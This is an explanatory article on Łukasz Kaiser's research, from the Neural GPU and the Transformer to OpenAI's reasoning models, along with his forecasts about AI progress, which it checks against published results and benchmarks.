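# Łukasz Kaiser on Transformers, reasoning models and the path to AGI

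## Kaiser's career and his research up to the Transformer

Łukasz Kaiser is a Polish computer scientist who began in mathematical logic and moved to deep learning in 2013. He and seven co-authors wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's large language models. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 150,000 times. He later helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In talks and interviews, he argues that AI advances when researchers learn to train models capable of more powerful kinds of computation, and that such models need less data to acquire a skill. People pay attention to his views largely because he worked on two of the advances he describes.

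Kaiser studied at the University of Wrocław and received his doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in 2008. He then held a tenured research post at University Paris Diderot. He joined Google in late 2013, worked in the Google Brain research group, and helped write TensorFlow, the company's software library for machine learning. He moved to OpenAI in 2021 and was still there when he gave *Learning Powerful Models* (Kaiser, 2025), a talk to the company's public forum on his view of progress in AI.

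He has probably left OpenAI since. *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an interview with him that the podcast Unsupervised Learning released on June 3, 2026, introduces him as a "former researcher at both Google Brain and OpenAI". The episode notes give neither a date nor a reason for a departure. An article on besthub.dev about his co-author Noam Shazeer's move in 2026, *Why the Transformer Pioneer Left Google for OpenAI*, still counts Kaiser among OpenAI's staff, but the podcast is better evidence because its host had just spoken to him. Sacra's *Pathway*, a profile of a start-up that builds "post-transformer" models, lists Kaiser among the company's early backers.

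### From logic to neural networks

Kaiser's thesis was about logic and games on automatic structures. An automatic structure is a mathematical structure, possibly infinite, whose elements can be written as strings of symbols so that finite automata can check the basic relations among them. A finite automaton is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. The whole numbers with addition form an automatic structure because an automaton can check a sum column by column while tracking only the carry. It can't check multiplication this way, because the amount it would have to track grows with the length of the numbers.

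Before joining Google, he and his colleagues also built Toss, an open-source system for games. Toss learned the rules of simple board games from a few videos of people playing, by searching for logical formulas that fitted the recorded moves. It could then play the games itself. So his interest in learning from very few examples predates his work on neural networks.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, a program goes through a very large amount of text and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numerical settings, to make the tokens that actually come next more probable. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of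 10%, the adjustment raises that probability.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without the correct answers that pretraining has at every token. The model tries something and receives a reward, perhaps only after a long series of actions, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned it. Much of Kaiser's later work depends on RL, but his first projects at Google used examples with known answers.

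The leading networks for text at that time were recurrent networks, or RNNs. An RNN reads one token at a time and carries a state, a vector of fixed size, from each step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector for the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the old state, hₜ is the new one, and f is the function learned in training. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, then all at Google, used RNNs to translate. One network compressed the source sentence into a vector, and a second network produced the translation from that vector. Kaiser regards this as the first model that was both reasonably powerful and reasonably easy to train.

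Kaiser measures a model's power by counting the resources it uses, much as a logician would. An RNN has a fixed amount of memory, called its state, and does a fixed amount of work per token, so its total work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This makes it similar to a finite automaton, except that its state consists of many numbers. Because a long sentence has to fit into the same state as a short one, details get lost. An RNN also uses modern hardware inefficiently, because each step has to wait for the previous one to finish.

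### The Neural GPU

Kaiser's first major attempt at something stronger was the Neural GPU, which he and Sutskever presented in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). They wanted a network to learn procedures such as long multiplication from examples alone, and well enough to handle numbers far longer than any in training. The name refers to graphics processing units, the chips that run most neural networks by doing many simple operations at once.

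The network works on a grid of numbers instead of a single state vector. To multiply two binary numbers, it first turns each digit and the multiplication sign between the numbers into vectors, which it places along the first column. For n symbols, the grid is n cells long and four cells wide. The cells outside the first column start at zero, leaving room for intermediate results.

Next comes a gated convolution. A convolution computes a new value for each cell from that cell and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. The gates decide how much of the old content survives. If s is the whole grid, the update is

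s′ = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

where ∗ stands for convolution, ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, and U and B for learned weights. The function tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. Both gates, u and r, are grids of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from s by convolutions of their own. Where u is close to 1 a cell keeps its old value, and where u is close to 0 it takes the new one. The gate r controls which parts of the old grid feed into the new value.

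The network repeats this update n times, then reads the answer off the first column. All the cells change at the same time, so the work suits parallel chips. Memory grows with the input length n, and n updates on a grid of length n make the total work grow with n², which is about what schoolbook multiplication needs.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on numbers of up to 20 bits (binary digits) and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, or about 600 decimal digits. Their best models made no errors in addition or multiplication. They needed several tricks to achieve this. One, which they called parameter sharing relaxation, let successive rounds use different weights early in training and then gradually forced those weights to become the same.

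Kaiser considered the Neural GPU powerful, but it was also hard to train and seldom learned the algorithm. In a companion paper, Arvind Neelakantan, Kaiser and others reported that adding random noise during training doubled the number of accurate multiplication models across 7,000 random restarts.

Even the good models had not fully learned multiplication. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Eric Price, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever improved the network with larger models and a more careful sequence of training problems, so that it could also handle decimal numbers. They then tested highly structured inputs, which almost never appear in random tests. A model with near-perfect results on decimal numbers of up to 100 digits could compute 2 × 2 but failed when a long row of zeros preceded each 2. Additions that required a carry across many digits also caused errors. Tests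 on random numbers, even long ones, can miss a rule that is wrong in special cases, so the error-free 2,000-bit result is weaker evidence than it first looks.

### Attention

Meanwhile, translation researchers had found another way around the fixed state. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let an RNN use all the positions of the source sentence while it wrote the translation, an operation called attention. Three years later, the Transformer kept attention and removed the recurrence around it, so Kaiser is speaking loosely when he calls attention "the big new invention of the transformer".

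Attention works with three vectors per token, all of which the network computes from the token's current representation. The query describes what the token needs, the key describes what it offers to others, and the value is the content it passes on. The network compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix the values. For all tokens at once, the formula is

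Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns a list of scores into weights by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the network is processing "it" in a sentence about a cat, and the query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1). Three earlier tokens have the keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The network multiplies the query by each key entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives scores of 4, 2 and 0. The keys have four entries, so it divides the scores by √4 = 2 and gets 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, the result would be about 14.2, closest to the value of the best match. Without the division, the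 first weight would have been 0.87. With long keys, the scores would spread out much further and nearly all the weight would fall on one token, which makes training harder.

A Transformer stacks many layers of this operation, and each layer runs several attention computations in parallel. For example, one can process grammatical structure while another links a pronoun to its noun. Small, ordinary networks between the attention steps process each token separately. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model adds a signal for each token's position. When a Transformer generates text, each token can use only earlier tokens, because the later ones do not exist yet.

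By Kaiser's count, a Transformer processing n tokens has memory proportional to n and does work proportional to n², because it compares every token with every other. The Neural GPU's memory and work grow at the same rates, but information in it has to move across the grid from neighbour to neighbour, while attention connects any two positions in a single step. During training, a Transformer can also process all the tokens of a text at once, and Kaiser considers it easier to train than an RNN.

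### The 2017 paper and its results

*Attention Is All You Need* (Polosukhin, Kaiser and colleagues, 2017) tested the Transformer mainly on translation. The standard measure of translation quality, BLEU, scores the overlap between a machine's translation and human ones from 0 to 100. The Transformer reached 28.4 from English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems, including combinations of several models. From English to French it reached 41.8, a record for a single model, after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. The best earlier models had needed far more computation to train.

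Those tasks came with millions of example sentences. Parsing, in which the model has to write out the grammatical structure of a sentence, is a more interesting test of Kaiser's argument about data because its standard training set, taken from the *Wall Street Journal*, has only about 40,000 sentences. In his 2025 talk, Kaiser cites parsing as scientific evidence that Transformers learn from less data, and says they beat RNNs on it "by a lot".

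Kaiser had helped develop the RNN that the Transformer beat. It came from *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014), which he wrote with Vinyals, Sutskever and others at Google. Parsing is scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's grammatical units that are correct with the share of the true units that it finds. Trained on the 40,000 sentences alone, the RNN scored 88.3 and the Transformer 91.3, which is about a quarter fewer errors. When both models also trained on millions of machine-parsed sentences, the gap shrank to 92.1 against 92.7. This is consistent with the better design mattering most when data is scarce.

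But the RNN in this comparison already used attention. Without it, the same kind of network had scored below 70 on the small training set. Most of the improvement in learning from little data therefore came from adding attention to an RNN, and removing the recurrence added a smaller gain. A specialised parser with grammar built into it, the recurrent neural network grammar of Chris Dyer and colleagues (2016), scored 91.7 on the same data, slightly higher than the Transformer. The parsing results support Kaiser's claim, though less strongly than "by a lot" suggests, and they come from one task and from models that differed in more than one way.

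### Who did what

According to a note in the paper, all eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. The note credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace RNNs with self-attention, meaning attention among the tokens of a single text. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first Transformer models. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled form of attention in the formula above and the use of several attention computations in parallel. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones developed and tested many variants. Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, an intern, spent "countless long days" on Tensor2Tensor, a software library that replaced the team's earlier code, greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

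Kaiser tells the story differently, as a search for computational power. RNNs were fairly powerful and could be trained, and Kaiser says he wanted a still more powerful model that was just as trainable, which "turns out to be the transformer". Uszkoreit started from a narrower problem. In 2016 he had worked on a small attention model without recurrence that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and it did well with about a tenth of the parameters (adjustable weights) of competing models. He suspected that attention alone would be enough for translation too, though his father, the computational linguist Hans Uszkoreit, doubted it. According to Steven Levy's 2024 history of the paper for *Wired*, Shazeer joined after overhearing colleagues discuss self-attention in a corridor. The paper's summary emphasizes quality, parallel computation and shorter training time, and does not mention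 computational power.

Like Uszkoreit, Kaiser was looking for a parallel replacement for RNNs, but his publications from those years show that he expected to find it in active memory and convolutions rather than attention. In *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?* (2016), he and Samy Bengio extended the Neural GPU to translation and matched the attention models of the day. In June 2017, days before the Transformer paper, he, Gomez and François Chollet published SliceNet, a translation model that relied mainly on convolutions.

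None of this makes his account false, but it is better read as an interpretation of why the Transformer worked than as a record of how the team arrived at it. Kaiser says the scheme is how he sees things "a decade later", and that it is too simple to be fully true.

### Other work

After 2017, Kaiser helped apply the Transformer to new areas. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018), he and his co-authors kept only the half of the network that generates text, a design that OpenAI's GPT models also use.

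He returned to the question of data with SimPLe (2019), an RL system for Atari video games. RL usually needs an enormous amount of play. SimPLe used a small amount of real play to train a network to predict the next images of the game, then trained its player inside that learned simulation. With about two hours of real play per game, it beat the leading methods in most games, and in some games those methods needed more than ten times as much play to match it. With far more play, however, the leading methods reached higher final scores.

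| Work | Year | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task sequence learning | 2015 | Shared one network's parts across tasks; a little parsing and image-caption data improved translation |
| Sentence compression | 2015 | Shortened sentences with an RNN that chose which words to delete |
| Gradient noise | 2015 | Added random noise to training updates, which helped very deep networks learn |
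| Active memory | 2016 | Updated the whole memory in parallel as an alternative to attention |
| Rare events | 2017 | Gave networks a lasting memory for things they had met only once |
| SliceNet | 2017 | Translated with convolutions that needed fewer parameters and less computation |
| One Model To Learn Them All | 2017 | Trained one network on images, speech, translation and parsing together; tasks with little data gained most |
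| Tensor2Tensor and Trax | from 2017 | Open-source libraries for training Transformers and other models |
| Generating Wikipedia | 2018 | Wrote encyclopedia articles from long collections of source text |
| Image Transformer | 2018 | Generated images with attention restricted to nearby pixels |
| Discrete latent variables | 2018 | Sped up translation by writing a short code first and the full sentence in parallel |
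| SimPLe | 2019 | Learned Atari games from 100,000 interactions with each game |
| Q-Value Weighted Regression | 2021 | Adapted a simple RL method to limited or previously recorded data |

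## Why Kaiser sees reasoning models as a new way to improve AI

Kaiser built his October 2025 talk around the question of whether machines can learn from less data. He describes attending a lecture at Berkeley by a robotics professor who has long used a slide to ask where our self-driving cars are. Kaiser wanted to laugh, because he had taken one to the metro in San Francisco on his way there. Then he realised that it couldn't have driven him over the bridge to Berkeley. A person with as much practice in San Francisco as these cars have had could drive anywhere in California.

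He thinks the same weakness holds AI back in science. Programming contests provide perhaps 100,000 past examples to learn from, but a mathematician studying a new object may have three or four papers.

Kaiser argues that learning from less data takes a computationally more powerful model. Multiplication shows why this might be true. A model that can only memorize cases has to see every product it will ever need, while a model that can carry out long multiplication needs only enough examples to learn the procedure. The extra power doesn't help if training rarely finds the procedure, which was the problem with the Neural GPU. Kaiser therefore borrows a picture from Sutskever in which one circle contains the powerful models, another contains the models people know how to train, and progress means increasing the overlap.

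Kaiser admits that "learnable", unlike "powerful", has no exact meaning in computer science. Researchers mostly find out whether a model is learnable by training it, which he compares to building planes without a theory of aerodynamics. His scheme is therefore more useful for explaining past advances than for picking the next one.

### RNNs, Transformers and reasoning models compared

A reasoning model is usually a Transformer with extra training. Before it answers, it writes a chain of thought, which is a series of tokens for its own use. The table follows Kaiser's comparison, where n is the number of tokens in the text and t is the number in the chain.

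| | RNN | Transformer | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fixed | Grows with n | Grows with n + t, and the model chooses t |
| Computation | Grows with n | Grows with n² | Grows with (n + t)² |
| Parallelism | Low | High in training | Low, because the chain grows one token at a time |
| What it can learn from | Any text, starting from random weights | Any text, starting from random weights | Verifiable tasks, starting from a pretrained model |

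The last two rows show the drawbacks of the extra power. A reasoning model has to write its chain before anyone can score it, so it loses much of the Transformer's speed in training. It also needs tasks whose answers a program can check, as in much of mathematics and programming.

Kaiser grants that adding layers also makes a model more powerful. But a bigger model needs more data, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so size alone does little to solve the problem he cares about.

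### What a chain of thought adds in theory

Kaiser ranks the three designs by how their memory and computation grow. The ranking looks different if one counts the steps that must happen in sequence.

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and a text lists n swaps of the cups. An RNN can keep the ball's position in its state and update it after each swap. A Transformer sees all the swaps at once but has a fixed number of layers, so a longer list does not give it more steps in sequence. According to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a Transformer that answers immediately can't solve this kind of task for all input lengths, even with ideal weights. But the RNN's fixed-size state loses details that attention can look up, so neither design is stronger in every respect.

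The result about the cups depends on an unproved conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes and their size grows no faster than some power of n. NC¹ circuits have simpler gates, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of n. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰.

AI has apparently not settled this question, though it settled many other famous ones in the field in 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's October release, lists 40 groups of computer science results, none of which separates the two classes. In November an AI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*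 (2026).

A chain of thought removes the difficulty with the cups. The model writes down the ball's position after each swap, and each new token does the job of an RNN's state. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a general version of this:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME′(t² + n²)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some Transformer can solve with a chain of t tokens. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. The prime allows for extra logarithmic factors. The first half of the formula means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a computer. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at its current position. The second half limits what the chain can solve, and the squares in it match Kaiser's estimate of the computation.

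How much the chain adds depends on its length. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of n adds little, but one that grows in proportion to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, the kind of machine Kaiser worked with in his thesis. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of n, the Transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time. The August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* adds that with no limit on the chain, a Transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

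So theory supports Kaiser's last step, from Transformers to reasoning models, more firmly than the step before it. But the proofs use slightly idealised Transformers and show only that suitable weights exist. They don't cover the "learnable" half of his argument, which is about whether training will find those weights.

### From school mathematics to o1

Kaiser traces OpenAI's interest in reasoning models to a test on simple word problems. The test comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which Kaiser co-wrote. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them, according to the paper. Kaiser recalls that GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, solved about 35%, even after training on 7,500 of the problems.

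The paper's remedy was a second network, the verifier. The team first trained a model briefly on the written solutions, then had it produce 100 solutions to each training problem. A program marked each solution right or wrong based only on its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict the mark. On a new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely correct.

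With this method, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly beat one of 175 billion that gave a single answer, a gain equal to that from a thirtyfold increase in size. But verifiers did not help when the training set was small, which is a problem for the claim that this approach learns from less data. More search also helped only up to about 400 solutions per problem. Beyond that, the small model's results got worse, probably because the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

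Another result in the paper is closer to Kaiser's later argument. When the team trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The model size and the problems were the same, so the drop came from leaving out the written steps.

The paper also estimated that if the trend continued, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, to solve 80% of the problems through size alone. In his talk, Kaiser says that solving 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters. The two estimates are roughly compatible. With parameters on a logarithmic scale, a straight line from 35% at GPT-3's size to 80% at 10¹⁶ parameters passes 60% at around 80 trillion, and an extrapolation this long could easily be several times too high or too low.

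He adds that the internet does not have enough text to train such a model, and this seems right. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power. At that rate, a model with 200 trillion parameters would need 4,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all public human-written text comes to about 300 trillion tokens.

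But language models outperformed the extrapolation before reasoning models arrived. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed a model of 540 billion parameters eight examples with the steps written out. It solved 57% of GSM8K's problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only answers. GPT-4 reached 92% in 2023, also by writing out steps, although its pretraining had included some of GSM8K's training problems. The extrapolation explains why Kaiser and his colleagues looked for another method, but it is weak evidence that better pretraining could not have solved these problems.

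At OpenAI, Kaiser also co-wrote the 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code, and GPT-4's contributor list includes him among the leads of the work on long context, which let the model read longer texts. For o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI lists him as one of seven people under "Leadership" of the reasoning research, but only Jerry Tworek is labeled "overall". Kaiser therefore helped lead the work, and profiles that say he led o1 overstate his role. Seven of the twelve GSM8K authors appear somewhere on the o1 list, which supports his account of where the project came from.

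According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the results that convinced OpenAI came in mid-2023 from a project called RLSlow. Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, spent that night at the office with a colleague, thinking about what it would mean for machines to become smarter than people. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

### How a reasoning model is trained

Pretraining's method doesn't work directly on a chain of thought, because nobody has written down the right chain, and switching from one token to another is a jump rather than a smooth change. RL avoids these problems because it needs only a reward for the result. When a program can check the answers, researchers call it RL with verifiable rewards.

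One GSM8K problem illustrates this. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Three of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left? The party drinks 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 sodas, which leaves 14.

A pretrained model writes, say, four chains of thought. Two of them reach 14. One forgets the person who drank 5 and gets 19, and one adds an extra 3 by mistake and gets 11. The checker gives a reward of 1 for each 14 and 0 for the rest, so the average reward is 0.5. In a simple version of the method, training then changes the weights in the direction

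(r − r̄) ∇ log p(chain)

for each chain, where r is its reward, r̄ is the average, and ∇ log p(chain) is the direction that makes the chain more probable. The two correct chains get a factor of +0.5 and become more likely, and the other two get −0.5 and become less likely. Over a great many problems, habits that tend to end in correct answers, such as checking a sum before going on, become more common. No person has to mark the individual steps. OpenAI has not published the exact method it used for o1.

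The checker relies on a correct answer key. Cobbe and colleagues print this problem as an example, but their solution gives 11 because it adds 5 + 9 + 8 + 3, wrongly including the last 3. With that key, training would reward the faulty chain and discourage both correct ones. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

The chain can also include calls to outside tools, which give Kaiser his clearest example of learning from less data. If someone asks when the San Francisco zoo opens today, an older model has to rely on what it memorised, which may be out of date. A reasoning model can search the web, read the zoo's page and find the hours. It needs to practise this on only a few examples, including some awkward ones such as a page in another language, before it can answer for any zoo in the world. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes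 later reasoning models that work this way, with full access to the tools in ChatGPT.

Web search is a good example of one strategy replacing thousands of facts, though it does not strictly require a reasoning model. OpenAI had already taught a version of GPT-3 to search the web in 2021.

### The AIME results

Kaiser's main evidence that reasoning models learn from less data is their scores on the AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high school students. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored about 13%. The preview of o1 scored 56% and o1 itself 83%, and by the time of his talk the best models scored above 90%. He argues that pretraining on most of the internet produced the 13%, and that RL on a comparatively small set of mathematics and coding problems produced the gains beyond it.

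The figures, including the 83%, come from majority votes. For its September 2024 post on o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI had each model answer every question 64 times and scored the most frequent answer. With one attempt per question, the scores were about 9%, 45% and 74%. The gap is about as large either way, so Kaiser's point still holds.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. OpenAI has not published how many problems it used for RL, so outsiders can't check how little data was involved. The reasoning models also used far more computing power on each question, and Kaiser notes that their scores rise with longer reasoning. Pachocki attributes AI's progress mainly to growing computing power and regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. The AIME results fit his account about as well as they fit Kaiser's.

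### What reinforcement learning adds

A more basic objection to the claim about data is that the model trains on the small set of problems only after pretraining on a large part of the internet, so the whole system has seen more data than a plain Transformer. Perhaps RL teaches the model little and mostly brings out abilities it gained in pretraining. Pachocki's own description of the training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" seems to fit this view.

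Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the idea in 2025. They gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. With one try, the RL-trained models beat the pretrained models they started from. With many tries, often hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and then solved more problems. A model that gets a problem right once in 100 tries has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256, so researchers can use this test to detect abilities that a single try would nearly always miss. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

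Kaiser's own team had seen something similar in 2021. As they trained the small GSM8K model for longer on the same solutions, it solved more problems when given one guess at each, but fewer when given 100. This was ordinary training on worked examples, without RL, so RL may not be the only cause of the narrowing.

Another 2025 study supports the objection. Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model by RL on a single problem, and its score on a standard test rose from 36% to 74%. One problem can't contain that much mathematics, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already, even though the result looks like learning from very little data.

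One reply to Yue and colleagues came from Xumeng Wen and colleagues, who argued that pretrained models often reach the right answer by bad reasoning. This is a real concern with AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, as judged by another language model, the RL-trained model stayed ahead however many tries they allowed. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found sound chains of reasoning in most of them, so lucky guesses can't explain all of the pretrained models' correct answers.

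Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia instead questioned the length of the training. They ran RL for much longer and on more varied tasks, and their model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. That suggests the earlier result applies more to short training runs than to RL in general.

The distinction between bringing out an ability and adding one also matters less as problems get longer. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion tries. If RL raises the rate per step to 99.9%, the model succeeds about four times out of five. Completing the proof is then a new ability in practice, even though the model could already do each step.

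AI has since moved far beyond the AIME in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. In his talk, Kaiser described problems like these, where only a few papers exist and the model has to think hard about them, and pretraining could not have supplied the finished proofs.

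It is less clear how much of this came from RL, because pretraining has kept improving too. Pachocki reports that the newer models are much smarter even when they write no chain of thought.

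## Kaiser's forecasts for AI, work and science, and his remarks on risk

Kaiser made most of his public forecasts in late 2025, when many commentators thought AI progress was coming to an end. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had.

### The slowdown dispute

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a well-known version of the argument in *The New Yorker*. He wrote that "progress on large language models has stalled". The podcast host Nathan Labenz quotes and disputes this line in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*. For several years, companies had trained each new model with far more data and computing power, and GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2, as GPT-4 was than GPT-3. GPT-5 brought no such jump, so Newport concluded that the method had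 reached diminishing returns. He counted reasoning models among the adjustments that companies make after pretraining, and he expected much less from these adjustments than from scaling.

Labenz thinks comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was only a few months old, misled people. Users made that comparison because OpenAI had released many more models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between earlier generations. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was much larger. At its launch, GPT-4 could take in about 15 pages of text at once, while the best models of late 2025 could work through dozens of scientific papers. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the top score had risen from about 2% to 25% in roughly a year.

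Making models larger had not stopped improving them either. GPT-4.5, a much bigger model from early 2025, scored about 65% on a test of obscure facts, while models of o3's class scored about 50%. But it cost over ten times as much to use as GPT-5, and OpenAI soon withdrew it. Labenz's explanation is that the companies had found a cheaper way to improve their models and used their computing power for that instead.

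In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Jon Hernandez, Kaiser said that a shortage of data was holding back further gains from scaling Transformers, but called reasoning "so young that it's only on this very steep path up". TeamDay's *Lukasz Kaiser* (2025), a short write-up of the interview, also quotes him as saying that researchers have scaled reasoning up only "a little bit". A month earlier, he had told Matt Turck, host of The MAD Podcast, that progress inside the laboratories was steady. According to IQ.wiki's *Łukasz Kaiser*, he attributed the differences between GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mainly to reinforcement learning, other training after pretraining, and better data filtering.

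Other people who had led research at OpenAI shared part of Newport's diagnosis. Bob McGrew, the company's former head of research, expected pretraining to hit diminishing returns in 2025 while reasoning took over, and argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that no further fundamental discovery was necessary. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling but, unlike McGrew, predicted another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

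So the dispute was mostly about how far reasoning could go, and events in 2026 supported Kaiser on that point. His claim about a plateau in pretraining has held up less well. Pachocki reports that newer models are much smarter even without a chain of thought, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau, although better data or training methods could have produced those gains without more text.

### The forecasts

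The table lists Kaiser's main forecasts. The December forecasts come from TeamDay's write-up, which overstates his role in o1, so their exact wording is less certain than that of his October talk.

| Forecast | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI winter is coming | December 2025 | Right so far |
| Progress may be very sharp in the next year or two | December 2025 | Right within the first year |
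| AI will automate computer tasks before physical ones | December 2025 | Right about the direction, too optimistic about the models of the day |
| GPUs and energy are the ultimate limit | December 2025 | Plausible, but hard to test |
| ChatGPT will become good at the proof language Lean, he hopes within months | October 2025 | Right about the direction, exact timing unclear |
| Gains will come from smaller amounts of high-quality data, drawn from personal and company records | 2024 or 2025 | No clear evidence |

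An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse after AI disappoints people, as in the 1970s and around 1990. No new one had begun by December 2026, but Kaiser didn't say how long his forecast should hold, so a later winter could still count against it.

Kaiser said he wasn't worried that OpenAI would buy more GPUs than it could use. Demand inside the company supports him. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that by mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at the prices customers pay. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI also has to serve more than 800 million users, which is one reason it trains smaller, cheaper models to imitate its largest ones.

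However, high demand doesn't prove that chips are the main limit on progress. In his October talk, Kaiser had instead named the research problem that reasoning models can learn only from tasks with checkable answers. Both statements can be true if computing power limits how fast the current method improves and the research problem limits which skills it can reach. In that case, "ultimate bottleneck" overstates the role of GPUs and energy, because more chips wouldn't provide a way to check whether a joke is funny.

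### AGI

Kaiser dislikes the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. According to TeamDay, he thinks the label matters less than the fact that AI can now "work for hours and do something useful".

Kaiser gave no date for AGI in his talk or in the published quotations from the Hernandez interview. When a student at the talk asked whether pretraining followed by reinforcement learning "can lead to where we want", he answered "maybe yes", if one understands the recipe broadly. Another questioner asked how he expected to overcome the remaining bottlenecks over the next two to five years. He listed the open problems (data without checkable answers, reasoning in parallel, the limited length of the context) and said there were many good ideas, but nobody yet knew which was best.

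Kaiser's own account of the field's history is a reason for caution about his claim that learning from arbitrary data is "our last main obstacle". He recalls that around 2014 some researchers similarly thought the RNN might be the last model anyone would need. He was more guarded with the Polish YouTube channel This Is World in November 2025. According to IQ.wiki, he suggested there that future advances may need new ways of learning rather than ever larger versions of existing models.

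### Computer work and jobs

Kaiser told Hernandez that reasoning models were "probably capable of doing most" tasks that people do on a computer, such as clicking, writing and programming. His best evidence was programming, where he said AI had gone from "okay" to "real help" in about three months. He said that half the time his colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write the code first. He expected robots and other physical work to take longer.

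*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is a demanding test of this. It gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small games. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

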